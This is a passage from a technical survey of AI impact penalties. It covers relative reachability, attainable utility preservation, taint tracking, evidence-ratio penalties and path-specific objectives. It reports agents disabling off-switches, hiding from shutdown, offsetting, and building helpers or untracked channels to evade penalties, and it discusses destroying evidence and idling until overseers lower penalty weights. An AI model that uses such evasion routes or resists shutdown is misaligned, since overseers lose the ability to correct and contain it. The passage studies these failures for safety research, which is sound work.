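Relative reachability replaced a simpler measure, $1 - R(s_t; b_t)$, which depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline. The simpler measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the penalty is the same for breaking a hundred vases as for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in a grid where a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it to one side. Neither push is fully reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the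 box. The simpler measure therefore penalized both equally, and the agent pushed the box into the corner, whereas with relative reachability it took the longer path.

The relative reachability penalty grows much more slowly as damage accumulates. Suppose a room holds three vases that the agent can break but not mend, and $\gamma_r = 1$. There are eight possible combinations of broken and intact vases. Breaking one vase puts half of these out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the tenth adds less than 0.001. An agent that has already broken several vases therefore has little reason to spare the rest, unless the designer gives extra weight to the states that people care about.

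### Interference and offsetting

The choice of baseline creates other bad incentives. One is *interference*, where the agent stops changes that would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it disturbs the dish.

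When the customer eats the sushi, the world can no longer return to its starting state. With a starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized for this, so it took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. On a scale where 1 is the best behavior and 0 is the undesired behavior, agents trained with relative reachability and this baseline scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

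An inaction baseline avoids this problem, because the customer eats the sushi in the comparison world too. But it can cause *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own work to match the baseline. In another test, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so an intact vase counts as a difference from the baseline for the rest of the episode. The agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

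Moving the vase doesn't reduce the agent's reward in this test, so once the agent has its reward, any positive penalty weight favors putting the vase back. The researchers tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and reported the best result for each penalty. Even at its best weight, relative reachability with a discount scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. The undiscounted version avoided the problem because it treats moving the vase off the belt as reversible and so doesn't penalize it.

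Naiff and Goel point out that designers sometimes want offsetting. For example, a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it afterward. Reversing an old change is more dangerous, because other people may have made plans that depend on the change.

A *stepwise inaction* baseline compares each action with doing nothing for that one step, which removes the incentive to offset. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the next comparison starts with the vase already off the belt, whether the agent acts or does nothing. The penalty for the rescue therefore applies only once, when the agent earns the reward, and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. Every penalty tested with this baseline performed well in both the sushi and the vase environments.

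*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. Its method gives the agent no incentive to interfere, but the paper leaves open whether the method creates other bad incentives.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with goals. They expect designers to make mistakes in the reward and correct them later, so they want the agent to remain able to pursue whatever the corrected goal turns out to be. Since nobody knows that goal yet, they measure the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, $R_1, \dots, R_N$:

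$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

Here $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could earn for goal $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued only that goal. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. The agent's full reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

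Dividing by the total makes λ easier to interpret. In the tests, reaching the goal ended the episode, which left the agent unable to pursue any other goal. The penalty for finishing was therefore λ, and finishing earned $1 - \lambda$ in total. With λ above 1, the agent never finished.

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designer wants. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and in one environment five were enough to prevent side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later applied the method to SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal, which came from a network trained on random exploration. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers.

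Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose the designers are about to shut an agent down. If the agent hides, it can pursue every auxiliary goal better than it could after a shutdown, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

Turner and colleagues tested several versions in five small grids. All of them avoided wedging a crate in a corner and bumping into a person, but most failed another test:

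| Measure | Baseline | Changes counted | What the agent did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Losses | Disabled its off-switch; put the vase back on the belt |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | Gains and losses | Disabled its off-switch; blocked a pallet on its way to a person |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | Gains and losses | Put the vase back on the belt |
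| Attainable utility | Stepwise | Losses | Disabled its off-switch |
| Attainable utility, looking one step ahead | Stepwise | Gains and losses | Disabled its off-switch |
| Attainable utility, looking several steps ahead | Stepwise | Gains and losses | Nothing |

### Delayed effects

The last two rows of the table differ because the stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is intact whether the agent acted or waited. By the step when it breaks, the vase is already on the belt in the baseline too, so it breaks in both worlds and the comparison never detects the breakage.

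The off-switch test has the same flaw. Suppose the agent has two steps to disable the switch before a shutdown, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount of 0.996, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The unscaled penalty for disabling it immediately is therefore 1, although preventing the shutdown gained the agent 250.

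The remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing for a while after the action, and compares that with a simulation in which it did nothing from the start. Turner and colleagues compare the two at a single later time, so they miss anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues include every later step, with weights that shrink over time:

$$RV(s_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V\big(s^{(t)}_{t+k}\big)$$

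Here $s^{(t)}_{t+k}$ is the state after $k$ steps of doing nothing, and $V$ is the quantity of interest. Suppose $V$ is 1 while the vase is intact and 0 once it breaks. If $\gamma = 0.9$, putting the vase on a belt that breaks it after two steps reduces $RV$ from 1 to 0.19, a loss of 0.81. If the belt takes 30 steps to break it, the loss is only 0.04. The agent can reduce its penalty by choosing a slower way to cause the same damage.

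Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. On a winding road, a car whose driver does nothing will soon crash. If the penalty always compares the agent's driving with that imminent crash, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. The designer could use "follow the road" as the baseline, but would then have to define a sensible default for every task.

### A helper that does the work

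Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure the abilities of a particular agent, so Naiff and Goel call them *indexical*. Stuart Armstrong described how an agent could exploit this by building another agent in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020).

His example is a grid with two buttons. The agent gets a reward of 1 when any robot reaches the blue button. The penalty uses a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 when any robot reaches the red button. Since the agent starts eight squares from the red button, its ability to pursue that goal is $\gamma^8$, or 0.43 if the discount is 0.9. The agent can build a helper robot from parts next to it.

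Under the stepwise baseline, the agent pays whenever an action makes the red button easier or harder to reach than waiting would. Building a helper need not do either:

| What the agent does | Red-button value after acting | Red-button value after waiting | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks one square toward the red button | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Assembles the helper's body | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
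| Programs the helper | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Attaches the legs and starts it | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Does nothing from then on | Same | Same | 0 |

The agent has to program the helper to act freely unless the agent heads for the red button, in which case the helper must leave that trip exactly as easy as it was before. The agent never actually heads for the button, so the helper is always free to act. The penalty doesn't register what the helper does, because it only measures how well the agent could reach the button if it tried, and the helper's program keeps that the same.

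Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing. The stepwise penalty compares the agent's action with doing nothing, so it is zero however much the helper changes the environment.

*In theory*, another of Armstrong's posts, extends the trick to many auxiliary goals. The helper watches the agent's next move. If the agent starts to pursue any goal $R_i$ from the auxiliary set, the helper takes itself apart. The agent can then do exactly as well at each goal as if it had never built a helper:

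$$Q_{R_i}(s, \text{build}) = Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing) \quad \text{for every } i$$

Every term in the penalty is therefore zero. The helper doesn't have to satisfy all the goals at once, because the formula evaluates each goal separately.

Armstrong acknowledged that this assumes the agent can build the helper in a single step, and that a longer construction process might trigger the penalty. In a discussion of inaction rollouts, another participant objected that a rollout would include whatever the helper did while the agent did nothing, so building it would incur a penalty. Armstrong replied in comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* that the helper only has to incur a smaller penalty than any other useful action. That seems plausible for a capable helper, which could balance the agent's abilities more precisely than ordinary actions can. But Armstrong worked out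 these cases by hand, so they show that the formulas have a loophole but don't show that trained agents would find it.

### Gaining power and losing power

An inaction baseline makes evasion harder because the comparison world never contains the helper. The agent can't bring its penalty to zero just by standing still, so the outcome depends on whether the penalty counts gains or losses in ability.

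If the penalty counts only gains, the agent is penalized whenever it is fewer than eight squares from the red button. In Armstrong's grid, the short route to the blue button takes 9 turns and passes beside the red one, while a route that stays far enough away to avoid the penalty takes 28. A heavy penalty makes the agent take the long route, for a discounted reward of $0.9^{28}$, or about 0.05. If the agent can instead build a helper in 3 turns and send it along the short route, the reward is $0.9^{12}$, or about 0.28. Building a helper gives a higher reward as long as it takes fewer than 19 turns.

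When the helper stands beside the red button, it can press the button on the next turn, so its value is 0.9. The agent is still eight squares away, so its own value is still 0.43 and the penalty is zero.

This works only if the agent gives up some control. If the helper would press the red button when told to, the agent's own value would rise to 0.9 as the helper approached. The helper also can't plan to press the button itself, because the agent could then achieve the auxiliary goal by waiting. Armstrong describes the result as a weaker rule. The penalty was meant to stop the agent from gaining the ability to press the button, but it only stops the agent and helper from pressing it.

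Penalties on losses are harder to escape. Suppose the red button is 15 squares away, so the agent's value is $0.9^{15}$, or about 0.21, and the helper needs the agent's legs. If the agent gives them up and the helper ignores its orders, the agent can no longer get the button pressed, so its value falls to zero and the penalty covers the whole loss. The agent can avoid this by building an obedient helper, but then the pair keeps the ability that the penalty was meant to protect.

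Armstrong concludes that helpers let an agent become stronger than the penalty is meant to allow, but not weaker. This is bad for attainable utility preservation, which is supposed to stop agents from gaining power. It matters less for relative reachability, which counts only losses. But relative reachability has this protection only under the inaction baseline, which causes offsetting. Under the stepwise baseline, which prevents offsetting, a helper can defeat both measures.

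Penalizing both gains and losses adds constraints, but an agent can still evade the penalty. Armstrong compares this to a penalty on changes in how much cash he has. He could keep little cash in his pocket by spending it, while carrying a bank card that would let him withdraw more.

An agent may not need a helper to reduce the penalty. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so the agent can reduce it by restricting its own options. For example, if the agent can stop itself from turning while it walks, it can pass the red button without ever being able to reach it.

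### Turner's reply

The helper works because the agent can keep its ability to reach the red button constant while becoming much better at reaching the blue one. In response, Turner proposed removing the separate auxiliary goals and measuring the agent's ability to pursue its own reward, $R$. An agent that gained power to pursue $R$ would then be penalized, and a helper that kept this ability constant would be no use to it.

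After several refinements, the penalty became

$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')] - \mathbb{E}[V_R(s'')],\;0\big)}{V_R(s) - Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

$V_R$ is the most reward the agent can expect from a given state, $s'$ is the state after the action, and $s''$ is the state after doing nothing. The numerator counts only gains in future reward, and the denominator is what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step. In the off-switch test, the agent disabled the switch at every λ up to 1 under the original one-step penalty, but only at λ up to 0.125 under the new one.

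This doesn't fully answer Armstrong's objection, because the penalty still compares acting with doing nothing. Turner published Armstrong's counterexample alongside the proposal. Suppose the helper is one turn from completion and needs nine turns to reach the blue button. The agent hardwires this program into it:

- If the agent finishes the helper on schedule, the helper holds the agent still for one turn and then sets off.
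- If the agent finishes it a turn late, the helper sets off immediately.

The button gets pressed after 11 turns whether the agent finishes the helper now (1 + 1 + 9) or waits a turn and then finishes it. Both options are worth $0.9^{11}$, or about 0.31, so finishing the helper carries no penalty. The trick delays the reward by one turn. Without the pause, the reward would have been worth about 0.35. Once the helper is running, the agent does nothing and incurs no penalty.

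Krakovna raised a different objection, that an agent's ability to pursue its own goal may have little to do with the harm it causes. She imagined an AI that earns reward for designing viruses in a laboratory. If it accidentally lets one escape, the resulting pandemic may not help it design more viruses, so the AI is not penalized for the pandemic. But it is penalized for reading biology textbooks, because that makes it better at its job. She also expected an agent with this penalty either to do nothing or to maximize its reward as usual, depending on λ, and noted that the design had been tested only on the off-switch grid.

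Turner answered that he was trying to prevent very capable agents from seizing power, not to prevent side effects in general. He agreed that the new formula had problems, including penalizing an agent for moving toward its own objective. He later came to prefer penalizing average gains across several goals. Armstrong's first helper exploits the gap between the measured goals and the real one, and averaging would bring that gap back.

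### What taint catches and what it misses

Taint tracking can close the helper loophole. Suppose the warehouse agent writes and starts a script that orders stock, then does nothing itself. The tracker marks the script and the four variables that the script changes. The penalty is 5λ instead of the 4λ for placing the order directly, so the agent has no reason to use the script.

Taint tracking doesn't require classifying the script as an agent. Armstrong considered adding the helper's abilities to the penalty, but doubted that "helper" could be defined in general. A helper might be a boulder that the agent has set rolling. It makes no sense to ask what a boulder would do if it pursued another goal, but a tracker could mark the boulder and whatever it hits.

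For this to work, the propagation rule has to cover both the helper's construction and its later actions. In software, that means treating a program's code as an input to everything the program writes. A tracker that follows only the data the script reads could mark the script but miss its orders. The helper can also use any untracked channel its maker could have used, so a script that leaves notes for the clerk evades tracking just as the agent did.

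Offsetting also works differently under a taint penalty. If the agent orders stock and then cancels the order, the order record still carries the agent's mark, so the agent gains nothing by undoing its work. For the same reason, it has no incentive to close a door it opened. It can instead get another program to overwrite the marked variables with clean data, which lowers the penalty even if the effect has already spread elsewhere.

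If the designer counts taint only at the end of an episode, an agent rewarded for queuing an order could schedule the order to run after the count. The count would then include only the queue entry, not the four variables that change overnight. A rollout could predict those changes, but a taint tracker records only what has already happened.

A taint penalty also doesn't count power that the agent has gained but not used. If the agent copies an administrator's password into a file, it taints one variable but gains the ability to change thousands. Attainable utility preservation would penalize the agent for gaining that ability, even before the agent used it, at least if the auxiliary goals depended on what the password controls.

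Baseline measures can count some changes that taint tracking misses because the agent caused them by preventing something else. When the warehouse agent shuts down the program that was holding back ten orders, an inaction baseline counts 41 changed variables, while the taint tracker marks one. Neither method counts the effects of withholding a warning. A starting-state baseline would count the order that results from a withheld warning, but also every order that the clerk places independently.

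*RLVP* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning with penalties for rule violations that software can verify, advises penalizing what a model does and never what it fails to do. It also found that a penalty with no reward for completing the task reduced success to zero in every training run. A taint penalty automatically excludes omissions, so the agent is still not penalized for withholding the warning.

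| Penalty | Quantity measured | Cheapest evasion or bad incentive | Counterpart under taint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, starting-state baseline | States the agent can no longer reach, compared with the start | Stop other people's changes | Stop the clerk's orders if they would carry the agent's taint |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | States the agent can no longer reach, compared with never acting | Undo the result after collecting the reward | Have clean data overwrite the marks |
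| Attainable utility, one-step comparison | Immediate change in ability to pursue other goals | Choose effects that appear later | Schedule effects for after the taint count |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | Change in the agent's own abilities at each step | Build a helper and do nothing | Use a helper that the tracker doesn't follow |
| Turner's own-goal version | Gain in ability to pursue the agent's own reward | Build a helper timed so that waiting looks equally good | None, because taint doesn't compare acting with waiting |

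All these penalties measure something narrower than the agent's influence. Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what one agent could do, so the agent can avoid the penalty by getting something else to act or by choosing effects that the comparison misses. Each evasion depends on the baseline, the timing or whose abilities the formula measures.

A taint penalty fails when an effect takes a route the tracker can't follow, whatever the effect's size. In the warehouse example, a penalty that counts the variables changed relative to an inaction baseline correctly rates the note as slightly worse than the direct order, while the taint count rates it as much better. The tracker would still miss the clerk's part if the order were ten times larger.

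## Attempted repairs and what they cost

If the designer learns that the warehouse agent is leaving notes to avoid taint, they could extend the propagation rule to cover the clerk, replace the taint count with an estimate of what depends on the agent, or change the reward so that the agent gains nothing by going through the clerk. Each of these stops the notes, but each affects the rest of the agent's behavior differently.

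### Spreading taint more widely

*SPA* (2026), a security system for language-model agents, propagates labels widely by giving every step inside a loop or conditional branch the label of the data that controls it. A step carries an untrusted email's label even if the email only determines whether the step happens.

A designer could extend this idea beyond software by marking everything a person does after reading a tainted message. The clerk's order would then be tainted, so the agent would have no reason to leave a note.

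The drawback is label creep, the buildup of restrictions as an agent reads more data. *APPA* includes a simple proof of why this happens. In its model, a label records who may read the agent's data and how much the system trusts that data. Each new input can only shorten the list of readers or lower the level of trust, so the label gets stricter a limited number of times and never relaxes. Once the label blocks an action that needs more trust or more readers, reading more data will not unblock it.

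APPA therefore adds ways to recover. For example, a disposable copy of the agent can read an untrusted page and return only a value in a fixed format, such as a ticket number, so the main agent's label can stay as it was. On 20 simulated office workflows, an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of its runs. It completed 35.0% without the suggested remedies for blocked actions and 56.5% without disposable copies.

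So much of this agent's usefulness came from keeping labels from spreading. Under an impact penalty, however, each recovery step would be another point where taint could be lost. The APPA paper acknowledges that a malicious copy could return a false value in the right format.

### Slowing label creep by design

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) measured how much the arrangement of agents can slow label creep. They used a simulator that contains no language models. Each task is a random network of tool calls, some of which need the results of others, and the simulator divides the calls among 5 to 20 agents. Certain calls introduce a sensitive label. An agent that picks up the label keeps it permanently and passes it on whenever it sends data to another agent.

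Gregory and colleagues define utility loss as the share of calls that introduce the label or run under it, because a security policy might block those calls. In the main experiment, five agents worked through 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each. They compared ten arrangements of the agents: a star, a ring, a hierarchy, a mesh linking every agent to every other, five random networks, and an ideal network with only the direct links a task needs. They simulated 10 million runs of each arrangement.

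| Arrangement | Extra utility loss compared with the ideal, when 4 of 20 calls are sensitive |
|---|---|
| Star | About 5 percentage points |
| Hierarchy | About 4 points |
| Ring | About 3 points |
| Mesh | None |

Networks with a larger share of the possible links lost less utility, with a rank correlation of −0.96. In sparse networks, data has to pass through intermediaries, which pick up the label and carry it into their other work. Adding agents also reduced the loss, but a mesh needs 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20, and somebody has to monitor them all. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents helped in every arrangement. Even the ideal network lost utility, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that designers also need ways to remove labels.

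For an impact penalty, this suggests letting the agent write directly to the one clerk who needs its report, instead of through a coordinator who deals with everybody. But the simulated agents didn't respond to labels, and an agent that loses reward for taint would consider the labels when choosing its contacts.

### When nearly everything is tainted

Suppose the warehouse's systems contain 1,000 variables, so closely connected that any order taints all of them. The agent can place its usual order, which earns 10 and actually changes 4 variables, or order a year's stock, which earns 12 and changes 400.

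| Action | Score if taint matches real changes | Score if any order taints everything |
|---|---|---|
| Usual order | 10 − 4λ | 10 − 1,000λ |
| A year's stock | 12 − 400λ | 12 − 1,000λ |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

With accurate marks, the agent prefers the usual order once λ passes about 0.005. With saturated marks, a year's stock scores 2 points more than the usual order whatever λ is, so raising λ never makes the agent choose the smaller order. At λ = 0.011, the usual order scores −1 and the year's stock scores 1, so the agent still orders the year's stock. Above 0.012, it does nothing.

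The taint may instead spread before the agent chooses, perhaps because logging in marks a server that every program uses. All three options, including doing nothing, then lose 1,000λ, so the penalty no longer affects the agent's choice.

Wide propagation can also make the agent clingy long before taint reaches everything. The agent would then have a reason to lock the clerk out before sending the stock report.

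### Dropping unnecessary marks

A more precise tracker could spread taint to the right places without spreading it everywhere. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels, which estimate how much information an output carries about each labeled input. These labels would saturate more slowly, but, as with covert channels, the amount of information is a poor measure of impact.

*Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) instead tries to identify which inputs a language model actually used, so that a tracker can drop the labels of the others. The tool runs a recorded prompt and answer through the model once and measures the attention from the answer to each input. Attention is the mechanism that moves information between positions in the text. A model often attends to text it doesn't use, such as a delimiter, so a trained classifier then decides which of these measurements count as use.

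Sightline limits how many real influences it misses by setting its cutoff from examples. Suppose the designer has one known influence from each of 1,000 software projects and will accept a miss rate of 1%. Sightline scores all 1,000 and puts the cutoff at the tenth-lowest score. If a new project comes from the same population, a real influence drawn from it in the same way falls below the cutoff at most 1% of the time. With the 1% limit, Sightline dropped between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a separate test on an agent under attack, with a 5% limit, it removed 50.0% of label creep and missed 3.9% of real influences.

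This would be a large improvement for a security monitor. It is less reliable under an impact penalty, because the guarantee requires new cases to resemble the old ones, and training changes the cases. If 1% of the agent's influence escapes the tracker and the agent gets more reward when this happens, training will make that kind of influence more common.

Xu and colleagues also prove that an input can influence the output even when the model's attention to it is weak. In their example, the attention weight on an input is about two billionths, yet changing the input would reverse the output. They compare this to an implicit flow through a branch that doesn't run. None of the 11,746 real influences they examined in one model looked like this, but nobody had trained that model to evade a tracker.

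### Charging for dependence instead of taint

In his 2013 post *Reduced impact AI: no back channels*, Stuart Armstrong proposed a penalty that doesn't track routes. His example is a comet on course to hit Earth. Governments have built a giant laser on the moon but lack the data to aim it, so they want a superintelligent AI to supply the coordinates, do nothing else, and switch itself off.

Armstrong's idea is to examine the future for evidence that the AI ever ran. The strength of this evidence is a ratio of two probabilities:

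$$\frac{P(S \mid X, B)}{P(S \mid \neg X, B)}$$

$X$ is the event that switches the AI on, such as an electron traveling down a wire. The process has a tiny chance of failing, so $\neg X$, the case where the AI never starts, is physically possible. $B$ is everything known about the world beforehand. $S$ is the state of the world at some future time, perhaps the approximate position and velocity of every particle fifty years later. $P$ is the probability that an ideal reasoner with almost unlimited computing time would assign.

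For example, if the warehouse shelf is full on Friday with probability 0.9 when the agent runs and 0.1 when it doesn't, then a full shelf gives a ratio of 9. If the ratio is close to 1, even the ideal reasoner can hardly tell whether the agent ran.

An AI that only minimized this ratio would try to leave the world as if it had never existed. It couldn't save Earth, because Earth's survival would be overwhelming evidence that it ran. Armstrong therefore exempts one permitted output and has the AI choose the action $a$ that maximizes

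$$\mathbb{E}'(U \mid a) \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}'\!\left(\frac{P(S^a \mid X, O^a, B)}{P(S^a \mid \neg X, \tilde{O}^a, B)} \;\middle|\; a\right)$$

$U$ measures success at the task on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is the penalty weight. $O$ is the output, in this case the coordinates. The superscript $a$ marks things that depend on the AI's action. $\mathbb{E}'$ is the AI's own estimate of an expected value, which the AI uses because it can't run the ideal reasoner.

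$\tilde{O}$ is the same output produced by chance. If the AI never starts, a noisy gas drives the output wire and has a very small probability of producing the same coordinates. Armstrong specifies the gas because otherwise an observer who saw sensible coordinates would conclude that the AI had been switched on in some other way.

In both worlds being compared, the laser fires at the same coordinates and Earth survives, so the AI isn't penalized for saving Earth. But if the AI had also copied itself onto other computers, the future would contain evidence beyond the coordinates, and the ratio would rise.

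This condition is close to noninterference. If no output is exempt and the ratio is 1 for every possible $S$, the future has the same probability distribution whether or not the AI runs. Holding $O$ fixed makes the condition resemble delimited release, where secrets may affect what an observer sees only through approved expressions. However, the programmer writes those expressions in advance, and the AI chooses $O$ itself.

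In the warehouse example, suppose the exempt output is the agent's own order form. If the agent orders directly, it leaves no evidence beyond the form. If it writes a note for the clerk, the note and the clerk's order are both further evidence. The agent therefore has no reason to use the clerk at any λ, and the designer doesn't need a propagation rule for people.

### The later version

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest several ways to measure impact, which they call $R$. One uses millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange:

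$$R = \max_w \big|\,P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\,\big|$$

$V_w$ is the list of values that these variables take in world $w$. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any such list. The hope is that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of the variables.

Another version still relies on undetectability. An ideal observer with complete data might detect even a harmless AI, so Armstrong and Levinstein reveal a random fraction of the data and ask how large that fraction must be before the expected ratio exceeds 10. A tiny fraction would be enough to detect an AI that reorganized the world. Their formula sets the penalty $R$ equal to the required fraction, which would penalize an AI more for being harder to detect, so a designer would have to reverse the formula.

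### Problems with measuring dependence

Neither proposal included an experiment, and both need a reliable model of a world that doesn't exist. Because that model belongs to the AI, the AI might be able to lower a badly defined penalty by altering the model.

The chance that random noise would produce a particular 100-byte message is about 1 in $10^{241}$. One reader of Armstrong's post argued that almost any other explanation for the message would be more likely, such as aliens manipulating the gas, and that the AI might then base its behavior on a bizarre picture of the world. The reader suggested asking for very short answers, perhaps one bit at a time.

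The penalty weight may also be hard to set. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine starting with a high weight and lowering it until the AI does something useful. There may be no safe range of weights, in which case the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Even a small visible success could change economic policy or the future of AI research. A reader of the earlier post added that an AI could deliberately do nothing until the designers had lowered the weight too far. Armstrong replied that designers might be able to block this kind of bargaining between successive versions of the AI.

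Both works also state that the permitted output is unsafe. An AI could choose coordinates that break up the comet but send a fragment toward a city. In the warehouse, a form that orders a year's stock escapes the penalty, as the usual order does.

Armstrong and Levinstein propose exempting a result instead of a message. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random process picks one if the AI is off. The exempt event is an announcement that the chosen stock did better than all the others, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening without the AI. The world with the AI must then resemble a world where somebody made a lucky pick. The warehouse designer could exempt the manager's announcement that the shelf was restocked on time. A year's supply would then count as impact, since timely restocking doesn't usually involve that much.

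Another possible repair is to divide a task between two AIs. To deflect an asteroid with a laser, Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob supplies the other. Each has to be low impact only in worlds where the other is off, and in those worlds the laser misses. When both are on, the laser hits the asteroid and Earth is saved. The method fails if either AI can see that the other is running. Alice could also satisfy the rule by building a robot that behaves well only while Bob is off.

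A penalty on evidence also rewards the agent for destroying evidence. One reader suggested that Armstrong's AI could do as it liked for 49 years, then spend the fiftieth restoring the world to how it would have been. Armstrong answered that the AI would have to recreate decades of art, engineering and human memories, and catch light that had already left the solar system. He also liked checking a longer stretch of time instead of a single moment.

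Those answers work for a planet but not for a warehouse, where the agent can shred the note and delete a log entry that auditors need. Armstrong mentions adding a camera feed to the exempt output, so that evidence on camera isn't penalized, though he warns that watching the AI isn't safe. A warehouse designer could exempt the audit log in the same way. The agent would then have no reason to delete entries, but the designer would have to make sure that the agent couldn't use the log to send messages.

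### Removing the incentive

The designer could also leave the measure alone and change how the agent's reward is calculated. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops this approach for "delicate state", the parts of the world that are easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as people's political beliefs. The designer calculates the reward as if the agent's actions had no effect on the delicate state.

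More precisely, the method evaluates an action $a$ by

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

This is the total reward if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$, while the delicate state $Z$ takes the values it would have had under a default action $\bar a$. The designer can estimate those values by simulating a trusted policy, assuming a rule for how $Z$ normally changes, or freezing $Z$ at its current value.

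The calculation removes every path from the action to the reward that passes through $Z$, so the agent has no control incentive on $Z$. It also can't intentionally cause an outcome in $Z$, according to Ward and colleagues' graphical test. *Human Control* (2023) describes an earlier proposal about shutdown as a special case. The agent in that proposal prepares both for being told to shut down and for not being told to, but its objective ignores how its actions affect which instruction people give.

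Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a tiny world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river.

| Agent | Behavior | Average reward | Average reward with an 11-point penalty for barging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
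| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with a 10% chance of a random action at each step | Takes the short way only if the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The researchers used the 11-point penalty only to judge the results and did not give it to the path-specific agents. Each agent calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does, so it expects to gain nothing by barging. But if it barges by accident, it takes advantage of the clear path.

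The second experiment used a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. The researchers treated these preferences as delicate, but let the system earn users' loyalty by giving good recommendations. Across 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the delicate state slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

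The preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations changed the preferences somewhat, and accurate recommendations changed them faster by repeating the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say the method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning unmotivated behavior is unlikely to harm it. They don't know how to prove stability in general.

### Cutting the path through the clerk

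The warehouse designer could treat the clerk's orders as delicate state. The designer would then score the agent as if the clerk had ordered whatever they would have ordered without the agent. A note brings no task reward and still carries taint, so it scores −λ, which is worse than doing nothing. Locking the clerk out doesn't reduce the penalty either, because the calculation includes the clerk's routine orders whether or not the clerk places them.

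The designer could instead cut the direct arrow from the agent's choice of route to recorded taint. Every route to a delivery would then carry the same taint as ordering it directly. The note would score 9 − 4λ, always 1 point less than the direct order. This is simple for an order that the agent could have placed itself, but much harder for an effect with no direct equivalent, such as a clerk changing their mind about a supplier.

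Both methods require the designer to know the paths in advance. If the designer cuts only the path through the clerk, the agent can still use a supplier, a script or the load on a shared server. Farquhar and colleagues list discovering the causal graph as an open problem for the method. They also note that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone can't determine path-specific effects, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

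Cutting the clerk's path also removes good incentives. A stock report is valuable because of what the clerk does with it, and the agent no longer gains from that. The designer would have to reward the report separately, for example by checking its accuracy.

Removing an agent's incentive to influence the clerk doesn't prevent it from influencing them. Suppose the agent keeps draft orders in a shared folder, and the clerk sometimes mistakes one for a request. The agent has no reason to cause or prevent these mistakes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader definition of incentive partly for this reason. It counts an objective as creating an incentive for influence if successfully optimizing that objective also changes how the reward function develops, even when the agent isn't trying to influence anything.

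### Using taint and dependence together

In the original warehouse example, passing taint through the clerk, penalizing every variable that depends on the agent, and cutting the clerk's path all lead to the same choices as complete tracking, but they differ in other cases. The table gives the number of variables the agent is penalized for. The dependence column compares the world with one where the agent does nothing, and no output is exempt. The last column uses the higher of narrow taint and dependence.

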